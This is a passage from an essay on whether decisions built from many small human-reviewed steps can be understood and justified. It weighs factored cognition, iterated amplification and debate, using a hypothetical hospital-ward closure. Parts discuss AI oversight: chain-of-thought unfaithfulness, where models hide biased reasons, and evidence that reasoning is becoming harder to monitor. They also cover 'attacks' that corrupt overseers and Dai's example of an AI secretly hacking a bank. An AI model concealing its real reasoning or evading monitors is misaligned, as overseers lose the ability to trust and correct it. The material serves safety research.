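| Each worker rates a few scenes without any summary | $60 | $22 |
| Each worker rates every scene after seeing the whole | $80 | $40 |
| Context tree | $210 | $70 |

For shortlists of up to eight scenes from the film, the context tree identified three to four times as many of the right scenes as workers who had seen only a few. For the story, it did about 50% better on shortlists of up to 11. Except on very short lists, it came close to workers who had seen the whole film or story.

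The researchers also tried a shorter version of the method, in which workers read the top summary and then rated scenes directly. This worked nearly as well as the full method for the story, whose summary mentioned almost every important part of the plot. It worked much less well for the film, because the top summary left out important details and workers needed the more detailed summaries in between.

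A context tree cost more than twice as much as paying people to watch the whole film, so it makes sense only when the material is too long for anyone to take in. Verroios and Bernstein built a puzzle that long, a grid of 462,400 words. Hidden sequences of related words formed digits and letters, and sequences of those digits and letters formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, most of the player's racket and torso were missing. Workers who had seen the rough picture then rated how much the digits and letters mattered to it, and the missing parts became much clearer.

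These results support giving people who judge the parts a summary of the whole. With the right summaries, the workers could recognise an important scene, which is a good part of understanding what a scene is for. They weren't asked to explain the plot or say how it would have gone if someone had not picked up the snow.

### What one page keeps of forty answers

A page of 300 words about Westbrook has room for seven or eight words on each of the forty answers. Its central paragraph might run like this:

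> Eastgate can handle all the district's births at least as safely as the two wards do now. Women in every village can reach it in time, and the longest ambulance journey, on a winter night, takes 41 minutes. The authority can find enough midwives and doctors for only one ward. Closing Westbrook would save £4 million a year after the cost of the move. If Eastgate is safe and within reach, either the staff shortage or the saving alone is enough to justify the closure.

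The last sentence states the savings rule, which the director didn't learn from forty approvals. When the government offers twelve extra midwives, the director can say that the offer doesn't change the advice, because the saving would be enough even without the shortage. Residents may hate that answer, but they can argue with it. If the rule is correct, a director who had read only this paragraph would answer the question better than one who had spent six hours and forty minutes on the steps.

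The paragraph also leaves out a finding that would reverse the advice. Suppose one of the nine travel answers is that an ambulance reaches the most distant village ten minutes after a call, because it starts from a station beside the Westbrook ward. One of the nine cost answers is that the authority can pay for the move by selling the Westbrook site, including the station. Both answers are correct, but neither seems important enough within its own branch to be included.

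If the authority sells the station, the ambulance will have to come from Eastgate, which takes about 41 minutes, and then drive back. A woman who would have reached Eastgate 51 minutes after calling would now need 82. If that is too long, women can't reach Eastgate in time, and Westbrook should stay open under either the staffing rule or the savings rule. A director who worked through all forty steps would have seen both answers, perhaps hours apart, and might have connected them, but someone who read only the page could not.

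Sending the page back down might help if it mentioned the sale, because the reviewer who checked the ambulance station could read it and ask whether anything in it affects that answer. But the page leaves the sale out. Whoever summarised the cost branch had no reason to think that the eleven words "The sale of the Westbrook site would pay for the move" mattered more than many others. The reviewer on the travel branch wouldn't see the cost summary either, if the authority followed Verroios and Bernstein and showed each person only the summaries on the path to their own question.

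A second page listing the assumptions behind each answer would probably help the director more than a longer summary. It would include "the Westbrook ambulance station stays open", and someone planning the sale could spot the conflict. It still wouldn't mention keeping Westbrook open for low-risk births, because nobody asked about that option.

### Looking underneath the page

A person who has the whole tree can also use the page as an index. As Wu and colleagues point out, someone who doubts an isolated fact in a summary can trace it to the original text. The director could trace the figure of 41 minutes to the ambulance logs, but it is hard to know which of the forty answers to doubt.

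In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues describe a way to find the faulty step when the final answer is known to be wrong. They worked at Ought on Elicit, an AI research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. They divided each question into small jobs for a language model and used a program that recorded the input and output of every job, even when there were thousands. When the model got a question wrong, a developer read the record, found the job that had failed, divided or rewrote it, and tried again.

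One of their tasks was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The first version chose the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from that. It was right for 71% of 48 trials. The 14 trials it got wrong had all used a placebo, and each time the first step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. For ten of those trials, the model received no evidence of a placebo. The answering step made no obvious mistake with what it was given. After the developers redesigned the task, accuracy rose to 98%. On the harder task of describing the placebo, it rose from 25% to 65%, although that test had only 20 trials.

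The developers always had the correct answers, so they knew which records to read, but nobody can give the director the correct answer for Westbrook. A complete record would still be useful if something went wrong after the closure, but before the signing it would mostly be a longer version of the forty steps.

#### Two routes to a placebo

The redesigned task also shows how a sensible account of a system's reasoning can be wrong. Reppert and colleagues had noticed that when they read a paper themselves, they looked for the groups in the trial and checked whether one group had received a placebo. They had the model do the same. They also added a second method, in which the model judged from each paragraph whether there had been a placebo and then combined the answers.

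According to the records, the improvement came almost entirely from the second route, although anyone explaining it would naturally have mentioned the first, which is how a careful person reads a trial. Whenever the first route turned up a likely placebo group, it also turned up evidence that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so its result was "unclear". A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time.

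A page listing both routes would have accurately described what the system did at each step, but misled readers about which steps its answers depended on. The developers found this out because they went back and read the full record even though the system had succeeded.

#### Explaining why each step matters

In Shi and colleagues' 2026 study, a model divided tasks into subtasks and raters reviewed its answers. The study used a more developed version of this kind of account, which gave the overall aim, the reason each subtask was relevant, and a final combined answer for the person to review. In principle, this provides much of what the director lacked.

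People still caught fewer of the model's mistakes than they did without help. Shi and colleagues report that when people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was safe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% on unsafe plans but rose on safe ones. On tasks about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer. Raters could edit what they saw, but they had little need to work anything out.

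This comparison can't establish that the accounts caused the drop, and it tested whether people gave the right verdict, not whether they could explain it. The same kind of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on tasks about when to treat groups of people differently, so the accounts may be useful for some decisions. The director risks finding approval easier after reading a page of good explanations, without being prompted to ask the questions that would test it.

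### Steps that produce a decision and steps that justify it

So far the page has been a fair summary of the tree. It must also describe the decision accurately, because premise 3 requires the steps shown to be the ones the decision depends on.

One system could answer the forty questions first and derive its advice from the answers. Another could read the records, settle on closure, and then write forty questions and answers to support it. Both might produce the same tree and the same page. But if the savings turned out to be tiny and the midwives arrived, the first system would reverse its advice, in line with the rule on the page. The second might still recommend closure for a reason that appears nowhere in the tree.

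Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer, but the answer may depend little on it. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave answers biased against certain groups of people and justified them without mentioning the bias.

Faithfulness is separate from readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring written reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). It treats faithfulness as a further question that needs its own tests. A page about Westbrook could be easy to follow and leave no gap in the argument, yet still describe reasons that played no part in the advice.

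#### Measuring whether a model uses its own reasoning

Researchers can't directly compare a model's stated reasons with its real ones, so they change something and see whether the answer changes too. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with three ways of answering questions such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

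In the first method, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and their answers in one continuous passage. In the third, a small-scale version of factored cognition, it wrote the sub-questions and then answered each one separately, without access to the original question. For example, it would answer that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004 without being given the question that compared them. A final step used these answers to answer the original question.

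The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and four tests:

- They cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for an answer. If the model reached its usual answer from the first few steps, it probably wasn't relying much on the rest.
- They had the model put a mistake into one step and continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably ignored that reasoning.
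- They added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. If the model was swayed by it but never mentioned it, the stated reasoning left out something that mattered.
- They arranged the examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A, and checked whether the model began to favour A without saying so.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one passage | Sub-questions answered separately |
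|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher is more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Final answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy lost when the examples favour A (points) | 1.2 | 2.8 | gain of 2.1 |

Answering the sub-questions separately did best on the first three tests of faithfulness, and the fourth showed no real difference between the methods. It did well on the test of suggestions because a model working out when Paramore formed can't be swayed by the user's opinion about the original question if it hasn't seen that opinion. Writing the sub-questions in one passage didn't protect against this, and lost even more accuracy than an ordinary chain of thought.

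This is good evidence for one of factored cognition's less obvious benefits. A reviewer at Westbrook who works in isolation can't see why 41 minutes matters, but the isolation also prevents the answer from being influenced by what somebody hoped to hear.

The mistake test needs careful interpretation because a conclusion can rest on several reasons. A system that followed the savings rule would still recommend closure if someone wrongly told it that there were plenty of midwives, but that wouldn't mean it had ignored its reasoning. This problem matters less when researchers compare methods on the same questions, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did.

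They also tested only one model, a relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and four sets of fairly simple questions. They say better tools for examining a model's internal computations could change their conclusions.

#### The join is still the weak point

Even when the model answers the parts separately, the last step gives it the original question again, along with any suggestion from the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that the model can still disregard answers that don't fit its bias, which may be why a wrong suggestion still lowered its score by 9.2 points. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one option, and the model chose the right one without explaining how. A reader would understand each of those steps but not know why the model chose that option.

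Reppert and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that when models answered every sub-question correctly, they still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time. Newer models do far better on such questions, but the finding shows that a list of correct answers doesn't determine what a system will do with them.

### Keeping the decision tied to its steps

The third method was about four percentage points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. Developers who mainly want right answers will be tempted to let a model consider everything at once, increasingly so as models depend less on written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that improving the basic training that teaches models to predict text also makes them better at reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's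 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people and programs monitor AI systems are weakening.

Training may also be able to make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for written reasoning that carries information about the model's final output. The reasoning then became more relevant to the answer, and programs that monitored it got better at predicting unsafe responses. This makes a written account more useful as a warning, though reasoning can help predict an answer without containing all the reasons for it.

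The authority could get a stronger assurance from the design of its own system. One model could answer the 36 narrow questions and the four branch questions. A separate step would then produce the advice, using only the branch answers and a written rule. Because that step would have no access to the hospital records, its advice would have to rest on the branch answers and couldn't rely on a pattern in the records that nobody had mentioned.

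The authority would then lose anything useful that a model might have noticed in the records but that no question covered. The branch answers would need the same treatment, or a hidden reason could enter at that level. But before signing, the director could check the page's account of the rule by changing the staffing answer, running the last step again, and seeing whether Westbrook still closes.

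## Whether the system understands what no person in it does

The director at Westbrook could read all forty steps, but nobody could read more than a tiny part of the trees Christiano had in mind. A tree with 1.1 billion days of work contains about three million years of thought, so premise 1, that one person understands and endorses every step, is false of it. Someone might reply that the tree as a whole understands the decision even if nobody in it does. If that is right, we still have to ask how the tree's understanding helps the person who has to sign.

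### Fifteen minutes or two words

Whether the system understands something that no person in it does depends largely on how little each person in the tree sees. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person with between 15 minutes and a day, who can read as much of the material as time allows and look at whatever comes back from the sub-questions. The reviewers at Westbrook are this kind. A low-bandwidth overseer can take in only messages from a fixed, finite set, whether they are the original question or answers to sub-questions. It can pass larger pieces of information to other copies of itself, but can't look at them.

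For example, a low-bandwidth overseer on the travel branch might receive the question "Is [a] more than [b]?", where [a] and [b] are labels for things stored elsewhere. The overseer asks other copies to look up each label, gets back 41 and 45, and answers no without ever learning that [a] was an ambulance journey.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says he would feel fairly safe if the set contained 10^8 possible questions and quite unsafe if it contained 10^30. Saunders points out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 two-word phrases, and that 10^30 corresponds to phrases of about seven words.

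With only 10^8 possible questions, the overseers don't need to be there. People could answer every question in advance and record the answers in a table. At one question every 30 seconds, 500 people working full time would finish in about a year. A machine could then look up each answer, and the tree would give the same results. Saunders concludes that if you doubt a lookup table could do some task, even when a system consults it any number of times, you should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

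This doesn't show that such a tree would be stupid. A computer does everything by carrying out a small set of basic instructions billions of times. Christiano hopes that a modest table of human answers could similarly serve as a "core" for reasoning of any complexity, but nobody has produced such a table.

### The case for seeing less

Christiano restricts what people see because some messages could make a normally cooperative person stop cooperating. He calls such a message an attack, and Saunders suggests that it might be a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. Using copies of the same person does not protect against attacks, since an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all, and a corrupted copy can pass the argument on. The more copies a tree uses, the more likely one of them is to see an attack.

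If overseers can receive only short, simple messages, researchers can search for attacks beforehand. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, and that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as people trying random questions. He therefore thinks it is feasible to test whether 100 million random questions include an attack, and he would be surprised if they included one that worked on a careful overseer.

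The scheme also requires that dividing a question produces simpler ones. Christiano measures this by asking how likely a person is to come up with a question Q when thinking of questions at random. If that probability is µ(Q), the complexity of the question is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

He assumes that half the time, the person thinks of some larger question and then picks one of the sub-questions that would arise in answering it. If every question has N sub-questions, then for a sub-question Q′,

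µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + ...) / 2N,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that could have led to Q′. It follows that Q′ is simpler than the question it actually came from if that question makes up less than 1/2N of the total. With 16 sub-questions per question, this is 1/32. In other words, someone who sees the sub-question should have less than one chance in 32 of guessing what it is for. "When did [a] happen?" does well by this standard, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or countless other things.

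Christiano is sure that this definition of complexity will need replacing, and a sub-question may be simpler for other reasons too. But the argument still shows a conflict between security and understanding. Someone who understands a step in a proof can say what it is for, whereas here the assurance that a step is safe is stronger the less an overseer can tell about its purpose.

### The translator who never sees the sentence

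People can use some of what they know only when they see the whole of something. Wei Dai gives the example of translation. A good translator can turn a French sentence into English but can't write down most of what they know about French, because much of it comes to mind only when they read a French sentence. If the tree gives each translator two words at a time, the tree can't use that knowledge.

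Christiano accepts this. He says translation quality will fall, and that after enough rounds the system may know no French and be able to suggest only that somebody consult a dictionary. He proposes to keep dividing tasks anyway. The system would have to learn to use dictionaries and human translators much as it would use any other information about the world, and to weigh the value of their help against the risk that they mislead it.

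Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that the loss goes well beyond translation. Before dividing a request into parts, a person has to understand what it means and what would count as helping. This knowledge may be just as hard to put into words as knowledge of French. An overseer without it would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a sentence had a second meaning. In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it hasn't grasped that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that a competent system should easily avoid that mistake. He agreed that a small core wouldn't reliably detect ambiguities at first, but hoped it would improve as more copies worked together.

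In the same discussion, Dai asked whether such a scheme would be using people as "human transistors", and if so, why not program the steps directly. Christiano answered that people given very small inputs can still express far more than hand-written rules. His main reason, though, was that even if someone did write the rules, they might be far too slow to use, and iterated amplification could train a fast system to give the answers the rules would eventually produce.

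Saunders thinks low-bandwidth oversight changes the nature of the whole plan. Instead of learning directly from people how to reason, as it would with high-bandwidth overseers, an AI system learns from an explicit account of reasoning that people first have to work out. He became more nervous about the plan after noticing this.

### A cat, one pixel at a time

Christiano thought that recognising a picture, which people also seem to do all at once, could be divided. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One says that it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed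 that an honest debater could win quite easily. A tree could follow the same claims in reverse, from the pixels up to the cat.

A reader of Saunders's post objected that this works only if people can say what distinguishes one category from another. Many of us can reliably tell apart two people who look alike without being able to say how. For such a pair, the debaters might not know what to claim about the ears.

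In 2018 OpenAI tried a simple version of the game with handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge who could see nothing else. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a more careful version, in which each image is divided into 36 squares and the judge, a small neural network, sees four of them. A second network that saw the whole image identified 99.2% of digits. The judge identified 60.6% when its four squares were random and 99.2% when they were chosen to support the second network's answer.

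That result is less impressive than it looks, because whoever picks the squares can also pick ones that support a wrong answer. When a single system chose squares to persuade a judge that had learned only from random ones, it named the right class less often as it got better at choosing. Judges that had learned from squares chosen to persuade them did much better, getting 95.8% of digits right with one system choosing and 92.3% with two debaters taking one turn each.

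These experiments test only part of Christiano's idea, because they leave out the chain of claims about ears and lines. They do support one of his points, that someone who sees very little of an image can still label it correctly. The researchers also trained judges who were told which answer the system was defending, and the best policy those judges found was mostly to believe it.

### The man in the Chinese room

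Philosophers have argued for decades about a system that seems to understand something the person in it doesn't. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which characters to send back, and his replies are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is writing them. Searle concluded that he would understand no Chinese, and that a computer running a program wouldn't either, since it does only what he does in the room.

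According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the systems reply reject this answer because a system running in Searle's head might understand things that he doesn't.

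In the translation case, the tree resembles Searle's room. After enough rounds of division, it might translate French using dictionaries and rules, although nobody in it knew French. The director at Westbrook, who has gone through every step personally, resembles Searle after he has memorised the rules.

In other ways the comparison understates how much the people in the tree understand. Searle has no idea that the characters are about anything, whereas the reviewer who checks the ambulance time knows what an ambulance is and why people call one. Searle wanted to show that no amount of rule-following produces meaning. The reviewers already understand what their own steps mean, and the doubt is whether many small pieces of understanding add up to a grasp of the whole. The systems reply is therefore easier to believe about the reviewers than about Searle's room.

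The claim that the system understands becomes harder to believe as the overseers see less. The person who compared [a] with [b] understood that 41 is less than 45 but nothing about childbirth. If a lookup table replaces that person, the tree gives the same answers, but nobody understands even the comparison. Anyone who thinks the tree understands because the people in it do has to say that it stops understanding once the table is in place, while someone who thinks it understands because of what it can do has to say that the people were never essential.

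Searle and his critics disagree about whether the system understands Chinese, but they agree that the man in the room learns no Chinese from being part of it.

### Knowing whatever the model knows

For supervising AI, it may be enough for the tree to know everything relevant that the supervised model knows. If a model designs a computer with a hidden weakness that would really let an attacker take it over, the overseeing system should know about the weakness. Christiano tried to make this requirement precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He called the property ascription universality, an awkward name chosen partly to show that the definition was preliminary.

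The definition needs a way to say what a system believes. For the overseeing system, A, you ask it questions and take its answers as its beliefs. The supervised computation, C, may not answer questions, so you infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, you can watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and work out how much it must think a pawn is worth. Different methods may give different results, and A's beliefs have to be better than those that any reasonable method assigns to C.

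Next, it needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. We can't require A to be closer to the truth about everything, because even a well-informed person is sometimes further from the truth than someone who guesses. Christiano therefore relies on the judgement of a third party. Let E¹ be the expectations of A, E² those of C, and E those of an observer. Then E¹ epistemically dominates E² from the observer's point of view if, for every quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

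E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

A dominates another system, from an observer's point of view, if the observer adopts A's expectations after learning what both expect. Suppose the tree at Westbrook expects 30 emergency transfers a year after the closure, while the model's planning makes sense only if it expects 50. If the tree dominates the model from the director's point of view, the director will expect 30 after learning both numbers. An overseeing system is ascription universal if it dominates every computation, given resources only slightly greater than the computation's own.

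#### Whose knowledge is it?

The beliefs in the definition belong to the overseeing system as a whole, so no individual in the tree has to hold them. The observer doesn't have to hold them either, and only needs to be willing to adopt the tree's expectations after hearing them. The director could be willing to do this while knowing almost nothing about why the tree expects 30 transfers.

Universality also depends on the observer. If you know a fact that the tree doesn't, the tree can't dominate from your point of view. Christiano says that a debate judged by someone named Alice can't be universal for him unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. He infers that Google's engineers might have good reason to believe their AI serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree.

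This is a problem for low-bandwidth overseers. Restricting what people see removes any knowledge they can use only on larger inputs, such as a translator's feel for a French sentence, so a tree of such people can't be universal from the translator's point of view. Yet Christiano doubts that any of his designs would be universal without the restriction, since complicated inputs may make people behave badly. He proposes judging the tree from the viewpoint of someone who lacks the same knowledge. When a reader asked why anyone should trust such a viewpoint, he replied that you should be fairly happy to learn that a version of you who didn't know much chemistry would expect good results from an AI system. He also admitted that a better definition would never lead to such a roundabout conclusion. The reader's doubt seems stronger than Christiano's reply, because the missing chemistry might be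 exactly what you would need to see the danger.

#### Ramanujan's street

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a hard case for universality. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu retells a story about a puzzle that a friend gave Ramanujan. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers on one side of house x have the same sum as those on the other, and the puzzle is to find n and x.

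The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and the answer is house 204 on a street of 288 houses. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When the friend asked how he did it, he said that it was simple and that he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem. Zhu asks whether HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could know everything known by a theorem-proving program that reasoned like Ramanujan.

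A tree might find its own proof, as the algebra above begins to do. But Christiano doesn't expect every good method of reasoning to come with an argument that people can follow. When a method lacks one, he thinks the tree has to learn from the method's past success that it works. He also wants the tree to work out what the method's internal quantities stand for, so that it can use everything the method implies about the world, not only its final predictions.

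A tree that did this would know much of what the program knew. It is less clear that it would understand the answers, since it might believe them because similar answers had always been right. Ascription universality compares what two systems expect and doesn't require either to have an explanation. It is a good definition for Christiano's purpose of making sure that a model can't deceive its overseers, but a system could meet it by knowing things the way the daughter in the house-fire story knows about the wiring.

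### Can a ship's crew understand?

Similar questions arise about ordinary groups, whose members certainly have minds. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship that he called the *Palau*. To fix a ship's position near land, sailors on deck take the bearings of landmarks and report them to a colleague, and another draws the lines on a chart to see where they cross. In Hutchins's 1995 account, the ship suffers a serious failure on its way into port, and the crew bring it safely to anchor. He writes that "no single individual on the bridge acting alone" could have done this.

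In *Group Understanding*, Kenneth Boyd considers two views of what it means for a group to understand something. On the deflationary view, it means that all or most of the members understand it. On the inflationary view, a group's understanding doesn't depend only on whether its members understand.

On the deflationary view, the tree doesn't understand the decision, because hardly anyone in it does. Boyd also argues that the view is wrong about smaller groups. He imagines two historians who each understand part of why Rome fell. One blames barbarian invasions and the other corruption, and both causes were real. Each can give a sensible explanation, but they reject each other's, so as a pair they have no explanation to offer. Boyd concludes that the group doesn't understand why Rome fell, even though both members do to some degree.

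Boyd prefers the inflationary view, though it has its own difficulty, which he calls the problem of distributed grasping. Most philosophers think that understanding requires someone to grasp how the reasons support the conclusion, and it is hard to see how a group can grasp this if none of its members does. Boyd proposes that a group's grasp consists in the way its members depend on one another.

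Every answer in a question tree depends in that way on the answers below it, but people passing buckets to a fire also depend on one another, and their chain doesn't understand anything. Boyd gives better evidence when he points out that a laboratory can explain why a drug works and apply the explanation to a related problem, abilities that Hills and others associate with understanding. A working tree that accepts new questions might be able to do both, unlike a finished record of forty approvals. If it could explain what twelve extra midwives would change, and why, it would pass the test that the director failed.

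#### Two doubts about group minds

Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that success of this kind doesn't reveal a group mind. When a group solves a problem, we need only suppose that several agents brought about the result, even if none could have done it alone. Four people can carry a piano too heavy for any one of them, and nobody thinks that the group is a fifth person. On this view, the crew of the *Palau* brought the ship in together, and no separate group mind knew how to do it.

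Ludwig's argument shows that we can't infer understanding from the fact that a group did something difficult, which is the inference people are most likely to make about a very large tree. It doesn't prove that groups never understand.

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, defends the opposite view with an example about science teachers who all privately deny that people are changing the climate. They prepare a school event together, study the scientific reports, and agree that as a group they will stand by the scientists' theory. Each teacher can explain the theory and say what difference it makes if a pupil cycles to school. Malfatti thinks that to understand something, you must reasonably endorse a good account of it that is intelligible to you. The teachers find the theory intelligible, but only the group endorses it. She concludes that the group understands climate change although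 its members don't.

Even if she is right, the conclusion doesn't apply to the tree. Every teacher could follow the whole theory but lacked commitment to it. The people in the tree may be fully committed to their own answers, but none of them can follow the whole account. To show that the tree understands, someone would have to explain how an account can be intelligible to a group but to none of its members, which brings back the problem of distributed grasping.

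The *Palau* is also a weaker precedent than it appears. The sailors knew they were bringing a ship into port, and the chart combined their separate bearings, so the navigator, who couldn't have taken all the bearings alone, could see where the ship was heading. In a tree of low-bandwidth overseers, no one would be allowed to see the combined results.

### What the person who asked receives

Suppose, despite these doubts, that a large tree does understand why Westbrook should close. The director asks it and is told "close the ward". Like the daughter in the house-fire story, the director then has excellent grounds for believing the answer but doesn't yet understand it.

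The director also cannot see directly that the tree understands. They need evidence, such as a long record of good answers or proof that its overseers resist attacks. That evidence also supports the claim that the tree's advice is right. The tree's understanding would give the director more reason to trust it, because a system that understands a decision should cope better when circumstances change than one that has only been right in the past.

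The director can get more than this by asking further questions. If the tree's answer is that twelve extra midwives wouldn't save the ward, and the answer includes the reasons, the director learns something about how the decision works. After enough answers, they may begin to predict the tree's answer about the next offer. That understanding would be the director's own, and they would keep it if somebody switched the system off.

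This works only as far as the director can follow the explanations. If the closure depends on one rule and a handful of facts, an afternoon of questions might be enough. If it depends on a million small considerations of roughly equal importance, the tree might answer every question correctly and the director might still be unable to predict the next answer.

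## Who can answer for the composed decision

A pregnant woman from the most distant village comes to the public meeting in Westbrook. Her first baby arrived within an hour, and she asks why the authority thinks a 41-minute ambulance ride is acceptable for her. According to premise 5, whoever understands and endorses a decision can answer for it. "Can answer" could mean that she is entitled to ask this person for an answer, or that this person has one to give.

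### Owing an answer and having one

Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that being morally responsible for something means being open to demands to justify it. Nobody can justify their height, so asking a man why he is so short can only be a request for an explanation. Asking him why he broke a promise can also be a demand for justification, because breaking it reflected his judgement of what mattered, even if he didn't think about his reasons at the time. Smith includes many oversights too, since what people fail to notice often reflects what they consider important.

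Smith was replying to David Shoemaker (2011), who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Something is attributable to people if it reveals their character, as when a mother can't stop caring about a son who has become a serial killer. People are answerable for what they did if others can assess the reasons they took to justify it. They are accountable if others may sanction them, for instance with anger or public shaming. Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

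Shoemaker and Smith disagree about a man called George, who buys his wife carnations every anniversary although she keeps hinting that she wants something else. In another version, George has affairs. Shoemaker thinks George is responsible in a different sense in each version. Smith thinks he owes his wife an answer in both, and that the affairs deserve a stronger reaction only because they are worse.

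On either view, someone can owe an answer without deserving blame. A director who closes a ward for excellent reasons still owes the people who used it an explanation. Legal liability is a separate matter of who must pay compensation or accept a penalty. The authority's insurer could pay a family on the authority's behalf without being able to tell them why the ward closed.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can owe an answer for harm they neither foresaw nor caused through any fault. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. In Kiener's view, it is enough that the driver caused the harm and had a duty, as every driver does, to guard against it. The child's parents can ask him what happened and whether he took care. He may only need to say that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it, but it would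 be disrespectful to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

Shoemaker says the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener's view seems closer to how people would treat the driver, and it is compatible with stricter requirements for blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses what people must know or be aware of to be eligible for praise or blame. The driver might meet none of these requirements and still owe the parents an answer.

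If Kiener is right, the converse of premise 5 is false in one sense, because people can owe an answer for a decision they don't understand. If the closure harms someone, the director will owe that person an answer, however little of the tree the director has read. But the driver's short answer wouldn't be enough at Westbrook. He didn't choose to hit the child, so he has no reasons for it, whereas the authority chose to close the ward.

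### What to tell a patient who objects

To answer the woman, the director has to say what the authority thought it was getting in return for her longer journey. Under the savings rule, that is £4 million a year. If she says snow blocks the road for several days each winter, the director has to know whether that would change the decision and, if so, be willing to look into it.

Reading out the forty approved steps would show her how the authority reached its decision, but would be closer to a witness statement than a justification. Kiener likewise distinguishes a witness, who reports what happened, from an answerable person, who explains what good they saw in what they did.

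The director doesn't have to persuade her, and she may still think when the meeting ends that no saving could justify the extra risk. If she asks why the authority didn't keep Westbrook open for low-risk births, the director would have to admit that nobody considered it. Someone who understood the case would recognise this as a gap in it, and could promise to examine the option before the ward closes.

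She may not ask until three years later, when the director has forgotten most of the case. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that separates answerability from liability, points out that holding people responsible means considering what they are capable of now as well as when they acted. After three years, a written account of the rule and the main objections would help the director more than a list of approvals.

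Premise 5 would also be more plausible if it covered only people who made the decision or have the power to revise it. Suppose a retired midwife with no connection to the authority reads the whole tree, understands it and agrees with the closure. She might explain the decision better than the director, but she had no part in it and can't change it, so the woman can't demand that she justify it. The director meets the condition, so the remaining doubt is whether the director understands what they signed.

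### The tracing condition

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what at least one person must understand for people to stay in control of a machine. The paper focuses mainly on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own.

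Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
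- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

The same person has to both understand a system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one requirement, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

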